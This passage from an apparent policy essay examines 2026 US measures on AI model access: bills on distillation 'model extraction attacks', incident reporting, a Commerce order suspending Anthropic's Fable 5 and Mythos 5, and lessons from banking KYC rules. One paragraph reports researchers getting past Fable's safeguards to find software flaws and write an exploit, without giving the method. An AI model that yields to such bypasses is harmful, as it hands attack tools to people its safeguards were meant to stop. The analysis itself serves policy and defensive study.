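| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Reports to Commerce within seven days | Introduced June 2026 |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, has gone furthest of the three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* dates the vote to 22 April, a day before the White House published a memo on the same subject. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

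As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the accounts for them. The department would publish the attackers' names, and the president could freeze their property in the United States. A committee of agencies would vote on whether to restrict American exports to them. The Commerce Department would set up a confidential channel for providers to report attacks voluntarily. Providers would face no penalty for not reporting attacks or not checking customers' identities.

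The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around an access control, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries, or from their concentration on particular skills. Providers already use much the same signals, and these produce the same false positives.

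Because a breach of a provider's terms can be enough to count as an attack, a provider could change what counts by rewriting its contract. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes critics of the bill who want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, since the government might otherwise rely on what AI companies disclose. The bill as introduced would make such summaries difficult because it bars the State Department from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission, so a company could be put on a public list based on a competitor's unpublished logs.

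The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). A shared definition would be useful because providers currently write their own. The standards would probably help small providers without their own investigators more than they would help Anthropic or OpenAI.

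Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting compulsory, but it mainly concerns what happens to a developer's models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, but doesn't list customer misuse. A break-in that a customer carried out with a model might count as a safety incident, but the bill would let the Commerce Department set the reporting thresholds. Developers would almost certainly not have to report an ordinary ban for fraud or spam.

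### The government's order on Fable and Mythos

The US government intervened most directly in access to a model on 12 June 2026, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the order as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. Formally, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

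This wording differs from a ban on foreign nationals. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules don't treat lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons. A Canadian living permanently in Seattle could therefore have kept using Fable, while an American in Paris might have lost access, since Paris is a destination abroad. Anthropic would have had to establish each person's location and residence status as well as check their passport.

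The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, yet applied the order worldwide. It also treated API access as an export. The department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

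Commerce could respond that customers can take away part of a model by distilling it through its API. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. On 23 June, a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

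On 26 June the government exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the next four days the government, rather than Anthropic, decided which customers could use the model.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, with conditions. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report any malicious activity to the US government. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, so Anthropic could again face limits on selling its models if it fails to report misuse. The conditions DW describes include none of the legal definitions, deadlines and protections that go with a bank's duty to report.

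### What uniform rules could fix

A provider that requires documents loses some honest customers to competitors that don't. Anthropic feared it would lose customers in the same way over data retention. Without a common rule, each company has a reason to check a little less than it thinks wise.

One lax company can undo much of the others' work. Suppose four providers sell models that are equally useful to an attacker, and each provider's check stops 90 percent of dangerous applicants. If the checks are independent, the chance that an attacker who tries all four gets into at least one is

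1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent

If one provider lets its standard slip until its check stops only 10 percent, the chance becomes

1 − 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 93 percent

A law that brought the fourth provider back up to the common standard would do more good than any improvement the other three could make, because an attacker would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through at the fourth even if the other three had perfect checks.

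The checks may not be independent, particularly if all four providers hire the same identity firm. If that firm made identical decisions for all of them, only 10 percent of attackers would pass, but they could use all four models. Honest people whom the firm wrongly rejected would be refused by all four providers, so a compulsory scheme needs a way to appeal outside the company.

A law could also give customers rights that providers' contracts often omit. It could require a reason for each refusal, a deadline for appeals and the deletion of identity documents. Compulsory checks would not necessarily increase a provider's power over its customers, although that depends largely on who writes the rules.

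### How well the banking rules work

Banks have carried out compulsory checks for decades, with disappointing results if judged by the money recovered. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2011) estimated that authorities worldwide seized or froze about 0.2 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure doesn't measure how much crime the rules deter, but it suggests that they don't make laundering very difficult.

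Banks also file many reports for each one that visibly helps the police. *Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018) surveyed 19 American financial institutions, whose software and staff had generated about 16 million alerts in a year. From these alerts, the institutions filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among institutions that kept track, the police followed up a median of 4 percent of reports. At that rate, they would have followed up about 26,000 of the 640,000 reports, or one for every 625 alerts.

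The institute represents banks, which would like to spend less on compliance, and the police don't always tell a bank when they have used its report. *Anti-Money Laundering* (US Government Accountability Office, 2020) is more favourable. It surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because investigators can make frequent use of a large database even if most of its entries never matter. For a model provider, this would mean that reports are most useful when the authorities keep them for years, but keeping them that long also intrudes most on innocent customers.

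Penalties for failing to report customers can make the reports less informative. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) uses an economic model to show that a bank facing heavy fines for missing a launderer will report too many customers, because it no longer separates strong suspicions from weak ones. A provider facing a fine for every attack it failed to report would have the same reason to send the police everything its classifiers flagged. At the rate of false flags used earlier, the travel company alone would account for ten reports a day.

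Written rules also don't guarantee that firms carry out checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. Under international standards, these firms should identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth it asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A government that makes KYC compulsory for AI providers should therefore test compliance the same way, by sending applicants with false stories and publishing how many get through.

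Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. The Accountability Office found that the three smallest banks in its sample of eleven each spent about 2 percent of their operating expenses on these rules, while the three largest each spent less than 1 percent. The leading AI providers already have identity checks and investigators, so a detailed law could protect them from new competitors.

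Some customers would lose access. Banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer firms and of charities working in war zones because monitoring them cost more than they brought in. An AI provider could easily make the same calculation about a small security firm, a toxicology laboratory or a refugee without a valid passport.

Compulsory monitoring is also difficult in the United States because the Constitution limits government searches. If a law forced providers to search customers' prompts for crimes, courts might treat the search as the government's own and exclude the evidence when the police had no warrant. This is one reason the rules on child abuse material require providers to report what they find but not to search for it. It would be legally safer for Congress to require providers to identify customers, keep records and report what they happen to find than to order them to read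 everything.

### When customers can download a model instead

In the example with four providers, a fifth option with no customer checks would raise the attacker's chance of success to 100 percent. An open-weight model is such an option if it is good enough for the task.

The government barred foreigners from using Fable after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to find several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them could produce the exploit, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. For that task, the order denied attackers nothing, and it took a useful tool away from defenders. Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted the order lifted, but other researchers can download Kimi K2.7 and repeat them.

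One easy exploit doesn't show that open-weight models can replace the best hosted ones for everything. Anthropic says the reported method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Whether a compulsory check is worthwhile therefore depends on the ability, and governments need to compare models before requiring a check. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability and whether it had tested all models against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

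Any advantage of the hosted models is also temporary. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, estimates that the American industry leads other countries by six to twelve months. If a downloadable Chinese model can match a dangerous ability nine months after it first appears in a hosted model, compulsory checks on the hosted model protect the public for nine months. That delay is useful in cybersecurity, where vetted defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. It is less useful against biological weapons, because a new vaccine or better hospital protection may take many years.

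Checks on computing power wouldn't close this gap. Someone who wants to run a downloaded model needs only a few rented chips, far below any threshold meant for training. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover university courses, hobbyists and thousands of ordinary businesses.

Strict checks can reduce how much misuse providers can see. In the earlier example, two stages of detection caught 72 of 100 misusers. If compulsory identity checks drove 50 of the 100 to run a model on their own machines, the provider would catch about 36 of those who remained, and nobody would monitor the other 50. The rule would still be worthwhile if the downloaded model were too weak for their purposes. If it were nearly as good, half of the misusers could continue unmonitored, while every honest customer would still have to prove their identity.
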